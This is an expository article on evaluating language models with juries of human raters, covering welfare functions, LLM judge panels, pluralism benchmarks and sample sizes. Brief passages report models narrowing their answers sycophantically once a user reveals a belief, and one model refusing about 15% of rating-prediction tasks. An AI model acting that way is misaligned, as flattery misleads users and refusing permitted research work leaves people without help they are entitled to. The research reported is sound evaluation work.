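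Raising α to protect minorities also gives extreme ratings more influence. If the dissenting juror lowers A's rating from 0.1 to 0, the mean drops only from 0.70 to 0.675, but the geometric mean drops from 0.52 to 0. Any juror can then veto a response by rating it 0, whether out of real distress or to help a favourite win. The median in *Jury Learning* offers little protection because it is taken over juries, not jurors. If every jury has a seat for someone with the same extreme view, that view affects every jury's average.

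No value of α removes both problems, because a score that responds more to a badly served juror also responds more to one who exaggerates a complaint. Moderate values, such as 0.5, limit both. Testers can also find careless raters by asking jurors to rate some responses twice, as Bakker and colleagues did, though a juror who exaggerates consistently would pass that check.

### Who chooses α?

The choice of α, like the choice of weights for objectives, is partly a moral one. The main argument for the mean is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles, and the group's, are consistent in the sense that they maximise expected utility. If the group's preferences also treat everyone alike and are indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group must rank options by the sum of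 its members' utilities.

The theorem applies to utilities that describe choices between gambles, and ratings may not describe those choices. A juror who rates three responses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 might still prefer the middle one to a coin toss between the other two. *The Sign Estimator* acknowledges a similar gap, since it defines utility for definite outcomes. Someone can also reject the premise that a group should judge gambles as an individual would, for instance because a fair chance of a good answer has value even for the person who loses.

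Researchers call the minimum "Rawlsian" after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the worst-off. The rule is harsh when applied to single responses. A response that all four jurors rate at 0.11 would beat response A, even though three of them rate it 0.79 lower than A and the fourth rates it only 0.01 higher.

Few people will accept either extreme for every use. A high average may be enough for a tool that suggests film titles, but a public body that must serve everyone has more reason to protect the least satisfied. A benchmark can publish the value of α at which the lead changes, 0.63 in this case, and let readers decide. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how models play two-player games, similarly defines several welfare functions for each outcome. In Chicken, a game where both players lose badly if neither gives way, the sum of the payoffs is often highest both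 when the two players cooperate and when only one gives way, whereas the minimum and the product are highest only when both cooperate.

### A human jury is not an LLM panel

Researchers also use the word "jury" for an LLM panel, a group of language models that grade outputs. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), three small models from different companies graded answers independently. The researchers combined right-or-wrong grades by vote and five-point scores by averaging. The models' grades served as repeated measurements of the same quality, so the aim was to average out their disagreement.

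On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4 alone, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost a seventh to an eighth as much. GPT-4's lower score was partly due to the prompt, and an instruction not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.725.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, go further by estimating how reliable each LLM judge is. Every output *i* has one quality score *s*ᵢ that all judges share, and judge *k* has a noise level σₖ. The chance that the judge prefers output *i* to output *j* is

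1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/σₖ)).

If output *i* is better by 1, a judge with noise level σ = 0.5 prefers it 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 only 62% of the time. A program estimates the scores and noise levels together, without human labels, and gives noisier judges less influence. On a set of news summaries, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human rankings, compared with 0.452 for averaging the judges' probabilities and 0.494 for treating all judges as equally reliable.

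Using this method on people would defeat the purpose of a jury. If someone reliably prefers the opposite order to everyone else, their judgments can't fit the shared scores, so the formula can only treat that person as very noisy. Even for language models, Qian and colleagues warn that without a known right answer the method can't distinguish "a consistent biased majority from a correct minority".

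LLM panels are also less varied than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that each had labels from 100 people. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation *r*, the panel is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. On another dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time.

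Panels can do better on other tasks. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where models discussed whether the steps in a piece of reasoning were correct, a panel of small and medium-sized open models scored 80.8, compared with 65.4 for its best member. But a reasoning step is either right or wrong, so this result is not evidence about tasks where people reasonably disagree.

Kohli's test counts the majority's label as the truth, so anyone who chose a different label is counted as wrong. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of data but compared how a panel of models split with how people split. If 60 people out of 100 chose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third, a good panel would divide in the same proportions. Across three sets of examples, 32 models matched the human splits only about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Li, Yu and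 Li estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise this to at most 4.0 people.

A handful of people therefore gave about as much information about human disagreement as the whole panel of models, at least on these tasks. But each model in the panel gave its own label rather than predicting a particular person's. A language model can still serve as a juror function, as one did for Bakker and colleagues, because it then predicts how a particular person would rate a response, and testers can check the prediction by asking that person.

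## What have benchmarks that keep every rating found?

A jury-pluralistic benchmark needs ratings from individual people, but many datasets publish only the majority label. DICES, PluriHarms and OvertonBench keep every rating, but for different purposes. A model does well on PluriHarms by predicting what each person will find harmful, and on OvertonBench by writing answers in which people recognise their own views. PLURALEVAL and PERSPECTRA start from opinions that people posted online and involve no individual ratings.

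### DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most annotation projects get three to five ratings per conversation. One part of DICES has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. Another part has 350 conversations, and 123 people in the United States rated all of them. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

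In the smaller part, each person answered 16 questions about possible problems such as bias and misinformation. A single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" label from that person. Of the 36,400 resulting labels, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

The majority's label differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The crowd was more lenient even though one "yes" out of 16 counted as an objection. The majority vote may be part of the reason, because it gives the same label to a conversation that 45% of raters find unsafe and one that nobody objects to. Anyone with the individual ratings can tell the two apart or apply a stricter rule, such as flagging a conversation when a fifth of raters object.

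Some of the disagreement may be error. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from disagreement caused by careless rating or badly designed questions.

DICES doesn't come with a way to score models, so testers have to add one. *SimBench* (2025), which measures how well language models simulate human answers, turns the larger part of DICES into 27,748 questions with an average of 72 responses each.

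### Scoring a predicted split

If a model predicts how raters will divide, the tester needs to measure how far the prediction is from the real split. One measure is total variation, the share of raters who would have to change their answers to turn one split into the other.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each split with the average of the two. For a real split *P*, a predicted split *Q* and their average *M*,

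JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*y*) log₂(*P*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*y*) log₂(*Q*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)),

where each sum covers every possible answer *y*. The result is 0 when the splits are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which the 2024 roadmap used to compare models before and after alignment training. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which of the two they report, and with which base of logarithm, since the numbers differ.

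Here is the earlier prediction that left out a view, (0.7, 0.3, 0.0), beside two others. The real split is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1):

| Predicted split | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.0) | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | 0.25 | 0.048 |

Total variation gives the same score to the first prediction, which leaves out an answer, and the second, which keeps all three. Jensen-Shannon divergence is almost six times higher for the first. But the first prediction's value of 0.057 still looks small on a scale that goes up to 1, and the third prediction gets a similar value for a different mistake, badly underestimating the majority. A related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real split to the predicted one, becomes infinite whenever a model rules out an answer that somebody gave. This detects every such omission,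 but one infinite value makes the average infinite. It is simpler to report a distance and, separately, how often the model leaves out an answer that people chose.

These measures also ignore who gave which answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. The actual and predicted overall splits are both 50–50, so the overall distance is zero, but the total variation distance between predicted and actual answers is 0.6 within each group.

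They also don't use the order of a rating scale. If everyone rates a response 5 out of 5, predicting that everyone will choose 4 gets the worst possible score, as does predicting that everyone will choose 1. For numerical ratings, the average size of the error is more informative.

### PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used that kind of error to test how well models predict individual people's ratings. One hundred people in the United States rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). The 15,000 ratings place each request on one axis from benign to harmful and another from consensus to disagreement.

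The researchers wanted requests that people would disagree about. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful, 62,612 in all. Other models labelled each version with the harmful actions, harmful effects and human values involved. A genetic algorithm then picked 150 requests with a wide mix of these features. Of the 150, 64% came from the middle three of the 11 harm levels and only 2% from the two extremes.

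The researchers chose the requests before the 100 people rated anything, so this method selects for expected disagreement. It worked reasonably well. The intended harm levels had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, and people disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One request that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Since the researchers chose borderline cases, the results don't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

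Features of the requests explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Ratings were higher for requests involving child harm, self-harm or criminal activity, and lower for those involving psychological harm, social harm or cultural inclusion. Traits of the raters explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no significant effect by themselves, although race and sexual orientation slightly changed how much weight people gave to child harm.

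Every person rated every request, so the two sets of features are unrelated and their contributions can be roughly summed. Together they explain about a third of the variation. A list of someone's traits is therefore a poor substitute for that person's own ratings, as Gordon and colleagues also found with their toxicity juries.

To test prediction, Li and colleagues gave models ratings of 100 requests and had them predict the ratings of the other 50. The examples were either one person's ratings or the group's averages. These are the average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

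| Method | Using average ratings | Using the person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shown the rated examples | 0.256 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4.1, shown the rated examples | 0.254 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4.1, given a written summary of values | 0.260 | 0.233 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 0.361 | 0.311 |

Random guesses had an error of 0.386, and GPT-4.1 with no examples had 0.263. Giving it average ratings therefore barely changed its error, while giving it a person's own ratings cut the error by about a quarter. WildGuard, a safety filter that labels each request safe or unsafe, had an error of 0.403, worse than random guessing, because yes-or-no labels poorly match ratings spread along a scale. Using its probabilities instead lowered the error to 0.364.

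The best models were still wrong by about 20 points out of 100. Some of that error may be impossible to remove, since people might not give the same request the same rating twice. Some of the gain from personal examples may also come from learning how high each person's ratings usually are, which is weak evidence of their values. A baseline that adjusted the group's average to each person's usual level would show how much of the gain comes from this.

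A few results are hard to compare because some models didn't complete every prediction. Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of them. Qwen3-8B's error of 0.197 nearly matched GPT-5's, but it completed only 65.6% of the predictions.

PluriHarms is a good test of whether a model could stand in for a juror. But people rated requests, not replies, so a model could predict every rating and still answer the requests badly.

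### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people about the answers themselves. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their 60 questions include 15 on politics and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For each question, the participant:

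- wrote a short statement of their own view
- rated responses from eight models, from 1 to 5, for how well each one represented that view
- voted on at least ten statements by other participants

A program identifies viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike, and it chooses the number of groups that gives the clearest separation. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups are meaningful but overlap.

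A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". Then

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found,

and a model's *OvertonScore* is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it.

On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants believed, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Its coverage was therefore 2/6 = 0.33, and its weighted coverage, which counts each viewpoint by its share of participants, was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

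The models' average scores over all 60 questions, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma was clearly below the average model. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight responses represented it, the score would be 0.69. On the weighted version, a model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, at 0.53.

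The two versions of the score can differ widely. On a question about gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two. On a question about Russia as an ally, it covered 4 of 8 viewpoints, but only 7% of participants held one of those four. With about 60 people per question, that is about four people, or one per viewpoint. The Overton window is supposed to contain answers that have some evidence behind them or that significant numbers of people accept, and one person in 60 is not a significant number. The unweighted score therefore depends heavily on how many tiny groups the program finds.

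The threshold of 4 matters less. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered it in steps to 3.6, the top three models stayed the same, although a typical change reversed the order of about 5 of the 28 pairs of models.

The choice of questions matters more. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the other 45, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini was significantly below average. Someone who saw only the political results would choose the wrong model for questions about family life. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found o4-mini in first place in an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions.

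### The automated version

Human studies are slow and expensive, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings on the political questions. For each prediction, they gave it what the person had written and the person's ratings of the other seven responses. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other seven ratings.

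Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human results, where 1 would mean an identical order. For each of the eight models, they replaced its human ratings with Gemini's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and compared the new ranking with the original. The correlation is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the other seven models keep their order whatever Gemini predicts. Moving one model by *k* places lowers the correlation by only (*k*² + *k*)/84, so if each replaced model landed in a random place, the correlation would still average 0.84.

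Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores is a harder test. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. It rises to 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the predictions ranked first. The human scores were also close together, between 0.22 and 0.36, so small errors are enough to reorder the models.

The researchers suggest using the automated version to pick promising models before a human study, and they used it to score three newer models. Grok-4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, the lowest of the eleven. The automated version overestimated Claude's score by 0.10, and an error of that size would drop GPT-5.1 from third place to ninth.

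### Views from online discussions

Listing more views can raise a response's OvertonScore, and the score doesn't directly penalize views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting *validity*, the share of a response's views that people support, alongside coverage. If people hold six views and a response presents those six plus six others, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 0.5.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measured coverage without asking anyone to rate a response. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits a crowd's answers to a question into non-overlapping claims, then counts how many of those claims a model's answer covers. They also released WildSCOPE, a dataset of natural crowd responses from several domains.

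Testers can apply this method to a new model without a new survey, but the people who hold each view don't judge the answers. An answer that mentions a claim only to dismiss it might count as covering the claim, even though the people who made the claim would be unlikely to feel represented. People who join online discussions may also differ from the wider public, whereas OvertonBench used a representative sample.

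Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A narrower answer may suit someone who wants help defending a stated position, but a user who mentions a first impression and is still making up their mind would miss the views most likely to change it. A benchmark with only neutral questions can't detect this narrowing.

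### Counting and matching arguments

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested whether models can understand a range of views that someone else has written. They took 762 opinions for and against 100 propositions from Kialo, a website for structured debates. GPT-4o then expanded each opinion into five arguments of about 100 words, using related Reddit comments as a guide to style, for a total of 3,810. The benchmark has three tasks, with 500 examples each:

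| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% (QwQ-32B) | 44.0% |
| Match an argument to the opinion behind it | 85.4% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 90.6% |
| Say which side most of the arguments take | 76.4% (GPT-4o) | 85.6% |

People counted correctly only 44% of the time, which may be partly due to the answer key. For example, Kialo lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions, and one of the expanded arguments makes both points. People's average counting error (1.01) was slightly larger than that of QwQ-32B (0.97) or GPT-4o-mini (0.94), so they lead on this task only when scored on exact answers.

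On the 47 passages that all twelve models miscounted, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high. Models often treated two wordings of one opinion as two opinions. The same mistake would distort a coverage score. If a response covers two of three views but a program splits the missing view into three claims, coverage falls from 2/3 to 2/5. Errors about which side a passage favoured often came from arguments that concede a point before rejecting it, as in 20 of the 34 passages that every model got wrong.

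The third task is an odd measure of pluralism because the model must reduce a mixed set of arguments to "for" or "against". None of the three tasks measures whether a model raises several views in its own answers. A model probably needs to be able to tell two views apart to present both well, but it might still present only one.

### Which of these benchmarks use a jury?

The strict definition requires individual ratings of a model's responses and a welfare function that combines them.

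| Benchmark | What people supplied | What a high score rewards | Does it combine ratings of a response by a stated rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Safety ratings of replies | No score for models | No, testers must add one |
| PluriHarms | Harm ratings of requests | Predicting each person's ratings | No |
| OvertonBench | Ratings of how well responses represent them | Covering viewpoints | Yes, by coverage |
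| PLURALEVAL | Answers in crowd discussions | Covering claims | No |
| PERSPECTRA | Opinions from debates | Understanding arguments | No |

Only OvertonBench fits, and only if we accept coverage as a welfare function. Coverage turns people's ratings into one number, and with the groups fixed, a higher rating from anyone can never lower that number. But the ratings measure whether people feel represented, which isn't the same as being satisfied. Someone could find their view fully represented in an answer and still think the answer is too long or poorly argued.

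DICES could support a jury benchmark if researchers trained a model to predict each rater's judgment of new replies and chose a welfare function.

The rule that OvertonBench uses is also only one of several that its ratings allow. Suppose three people share one viewpoint, a fourth holds another, and they rate two responses:

| | Response E | Response F |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the group of three | 5, 5, 2 | 4, 4, 3 |
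| Rating from the fourth person | 3 | 4 |
| Coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted coverage | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean rating | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Share of people who gave at least 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 3 |

E and F tie on both coverage and the mean. E scores higher on weighted coverage, because the group of three averages exactly 4 for E and just under 4 for F. But more people feel mostly represented by F, and F's least satisfied reader is better off than E's. The researchers have released their data, so anyone who prefers a different rule can recalculate the scores without another survey.

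## Whose ratings count, and how many are enough?

Changing the raters can alter a benchmark's result as much as changing the rule that combines their ratings. The makers of a jury-pluralistic benchmark can draw jurors at random from the public, give extra seats to the people a system affects most, or appoint experts.

A random sample suits a general-purpose chatbot because it represents each view roughly in proportion to the number of people who hold it. It works less well when the harm falls on a few. Suppose frequently harassed users are 10% of a forum's members, and 60% of them object to a moderation decision, compared with 10% of everyone else. A random jury will report that about 15% object, while a jury with half its seats reserved for harassed users will report 35%. The 15% is an estimate of how many members object. The 35% also depends on a decision to give each harassed user nine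 times as much weight as each of the remaining members, and the benchmark's makers should state and defend that decision.

Experts are well suited to rating things that training helps people judge. A doctor can judge whether advice about a cancer trial is accurate, but patients know best whether it made them feel pressured. A benchmark can use both kinds of juror if it scores accuracy and satisfaction as separate objectives.

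Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the choice of raters affects the people who later use a model. They collected ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people, then simulated panels that each chose the model its members rated highest on average. For the US population as a whole, larger panels tended to choose better models than smaller ones, and 100 people drawn from the full US sample did better than 100 men. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population better on average than representative panels did, but these choices left non-white users worse off.

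No panel could have picked one model that most people would prefer. When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others picked at random, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if people liked all four equally.

### Two ways to recruit raters

PRISM covers many countries thinly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India in more depth.

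| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from five countries |
| Source of raters | Prolific, a website for research participants | A data-labelling platform |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Raters in demographically balanced subsets | 473 (UK and US) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

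PRISM's participants chose what to talk about, and their choices show which subjects matter to different people. But two people rarely rated the same response, so it is hard to tell whether their ratings differ because of taste or topic. Community Alignment is closer to what a jury needs because it has thousands of prompts that at least ten people answered and more ratings from which to learn each person's preferences.

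Both groups of raters consist of people who sign up for paid online tasks, so neither is a random sample of the public. Kirk and colleagues say that their sample leans white, Western and educated. Balancing a sample by age, gender and ethnicity doesn't correct for other ways these people differ from the public.

### Views that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown, so hiring more raters won't reveal a preference for something that isn't offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but must choose between an apple and a banana. If this person picks the banana, the data will show only that they like bananas.

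The same researchers also ran a survey to see how often this might happen. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. For everyday chatbot prompts, each participant chose among a default model response and three that the researchers had selected to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from economic and physical security to personal autonomy.

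People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards the secular and autonomous ends. That range matched only 41% of people's measured preferences. The main analysis excluded cases where someone picked the default response, so it may understate how many people are content with what models already write.

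To build a preference dataset, researchers usually have a model write several responses independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses written this way contained at least one that leaned traditional. Asking the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this method for Community Alignment. The method still depends on the model's own idea of which values people hold. In the 40% of sets with no traditional response, someone with traditional values would again have nothing suitable to choose.

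In a jury-pluralistic benchmark, the model that predicts jurors' ratings can't learn who would have favored a view if no response in its training data expressed it. A rating slider like PRISM's helps a little, because a rater can give every response a low score, but low scores don't show what was missing. Written reasons can show this, and Community Alignment includes them for 44% of comparisons.

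### How many jurors?

If 20 of 100 jurors object to a response, the standard error of that rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If two of 10 jurors in a subgroup object, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 13 points, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Even if none of the 10 objected, the subgroup's true rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate a sample of 10 would contain no objectors about one time in 20.

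Each of Community Alignment's shared prompts has at least ten raters. Ten raters are enough to show that people disagree, but not to measure how many object to a particular response.

A small group needs as many jurors as a large one for the same precision. If a group is 10% of the population, a random sample needs about 1,000 people to include 100 of its members. Recruiting 100 people from the group and 100 from everyone else, then weighting their answers by population share, is cheaper. If 20% of each group object, this weighted sample has a standard error of 4 percentage points for the small group and 3.6 for the population. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 members of the small group, giving standard errors of 8.9 points for the group and 2.8 for the population. Because the answers are weighted, recruiting extra members makes a group's figure more precise without giving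 the group more influence, unlike reserving half the seats for harassed users.

Rankings of models need large samples too. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 people from PRISM, the top ten models were nearly tied, because the noise was larger than the differences between them. The ranking also depended on where people lived. Mistral-7B, for example, rose seven places among participants in Africa.

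### More items or more raters?

A budget for 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 responses rated by one person each or ten responses rated by 100 people each. The better split depends on what the score measures and on whether the same people rate every response.

Suppose each of *K* jurors rates the same *N* responses. The variance of the average rating is

*s*²(items)/*N* + *s*²(jurors)/*K* + *s*²(rest)/(*NK*),

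where the three standard deviations describe how much responses differ in quality, how much jurors differ in leniency, and everything else. If new jurors rate every response, leniency averages out over all *NK* people, so the middle term becomes *s*²(jurors)/(*NK*). With standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard errors are:

| Responses × raters per response | New jurors for each response | Same jurors throughout |
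|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

One rater per response is best when the jurors are new each time, but about 16 is best when the same jurors are used throughout. If two models answer the same questions for the same jurors, differences in the jurors' leniency cancel out, but a juror who dislikes one model's style on every question still affects the comparison.

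Some studies favour rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that system rankings were more stable when each document received one rating than when half as many documents received two each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies how to predict a panel's labels for an item. Spreading the budget across items did better at all 15 budget settings tested, and the second extra label on an item helped less than half as much as the first.

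Others favour more raters. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to reliably separate two models on every dataset for at least one metric. The design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the answer depends on the metric. More items generally help most when a model only has to match the majority's label, and more raters when the score uses the full spread of opinion.

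Jury scores usually belong to the second kind. If 20% of people would object to a response, a panel of three has a 51% chance of containing no objector. With ten raters the chance is 11%, and with 20 it is about 1%. With three raters, a benchmark that reports the least satisfied juror's rating would therefore miss about half of these problems, however many responses the panel rated.

Treating repeat raters as new people makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to simulate a model that matched people's responses and a worse one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They then counted the ratings needed to tell the two apart. On a set of social media comments where the same raters had labelled batches of 20, accuracy against the majority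 label needed 500 ratings if the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 if it accounted for them. On DICES, the set of chatbot conversations described earlier, 1,000 ratings were enough under both analyses when the score compared label frequencies, but the design that needed the fewest ratings went from 40 raters per conversation to 100. Telling apart models that are closer in quality would take more ratings than these.

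### Groups or individuals?

An overall result can match the population exactly and still be wrong about every group in it, as in Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example, where a model swaps two groups' rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Ten jurors per group would reveal an error that large, since 0.6 is nearly five standard errors with that many jurors. An error of 0.1 takes about 64 jurors per group just to reach two standard errors.

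Testers can't check every possible group this way. Dividing 100 jurors by two genders, five age bands and four ethnic groups makes 40 cells, averaging 2.5 people each.

Group labels are also weak evidence about a particular person, as the PluriHarms ratings showed. A juror model given only someone's age, gender and ethnicity has to predict the typical answer for such people, and if it exaggerates that answer, it produces a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that demographic labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and shouldn't be treated as evidence that a group shares one viewpoint. A benchmark could follow this advice by using groups to recruit jurors and check for errors, while predicting each juror's ratings from their own history.

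Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested whether group information can improve on that. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts. It contains several small networks and uses the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics to choose two or three of them for each prediction. On five datasets, they compared it with several other models and with a version of Jury Learning that puts the same information through a single network.

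DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on toxic comments, and for most groups on offensive comments and doctor-patient conversations. It tied with the best models for some groups on politeness. It did worse on DICES, where demographics had little influence on the ratings and a fine-tuned Llama model did best. Jury Learning was often among the runners-up but did much worse on the toxic comments.

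That last result is surprising because Gordon and colleagues developed Jury Learning on the same set of comments. One possible reason is that only 40% of raters appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% on the other four datasets, which left less history on individual raters to use. Group information may be most useful for new jurors, for whom stereotyping is also hardest to detect.

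### Can a model stand in for a juror?

DEM-MoE and Jury Learning learn from people's ratings. A cheaper method is to describe a person to a language model and ask how that person would rate something. Xu and colleagues tried this with four open models and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the dataset's average rating. The best model beat the baseline on three datasets. All four did worse than the baseline on politeness, where their lowest average error was 0.93 points compared with 0.85, and on doctor–patient conversations, where it was 0.99 compared with 0.87. The researchers advise against ever substituting such ratings for those of real, diverse people.

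Newer models predict survey results better, but they are still only about as accurate as a small poll. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on estimating the share of a population that would choose each answer. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. The models were worth 6 to 23 people on older surveys and 7 to 49 on polls taken after their training. On a question that splits people 60–40, a random sample of 23 people would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

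As with LLM panels, adding more models hardly helps. All 16 together were worth 25 people on the older surveys, compared with 23 for the best model alone. Agreement between models is also poor evidence that they are right. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges correlated less with the average human rating for responses that people disagreed about, and also for responses of similar quality.

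Part of that drop may be statistical. If disputed responses all have middling average ratings, the correlation will fall even if a judge is no less accurate. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the responses' true averages also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.71, but if theirs is only 0.2, the correlation is 0.37. Comparing the size of the judge's errors on disputed and undisputed responses would separate the two explanations.

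A study of conversations found a similar pattern using a measure that doesn't have this problem. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people label each of about 30,000 possible next turns in a dialogue, most of them written by language models. They then checked how often an LLM judge gave the label that most people had chosen:

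| Agreement among the five people | LLM judge, yes or no | LLM judge, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two chose the winning label | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four did | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five did | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The five people all agreed on only about a quarter of the cases. The judge was most accurate on these cases, where any one person's rating could have replaced the whole jury's. The yes-or-no figures look better partly because a judge with two options is often right by chance.

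### What a simulated jury has to pass

A simulated jury needs to be tested on people and responses held out of its training data. Some responses should come from newer models, because a predictor trained on older chatbots' responses may misjudge a new style. The jury should also predict ratings better than simple baselines, such as each juror's usual rating and the average rating of each response.

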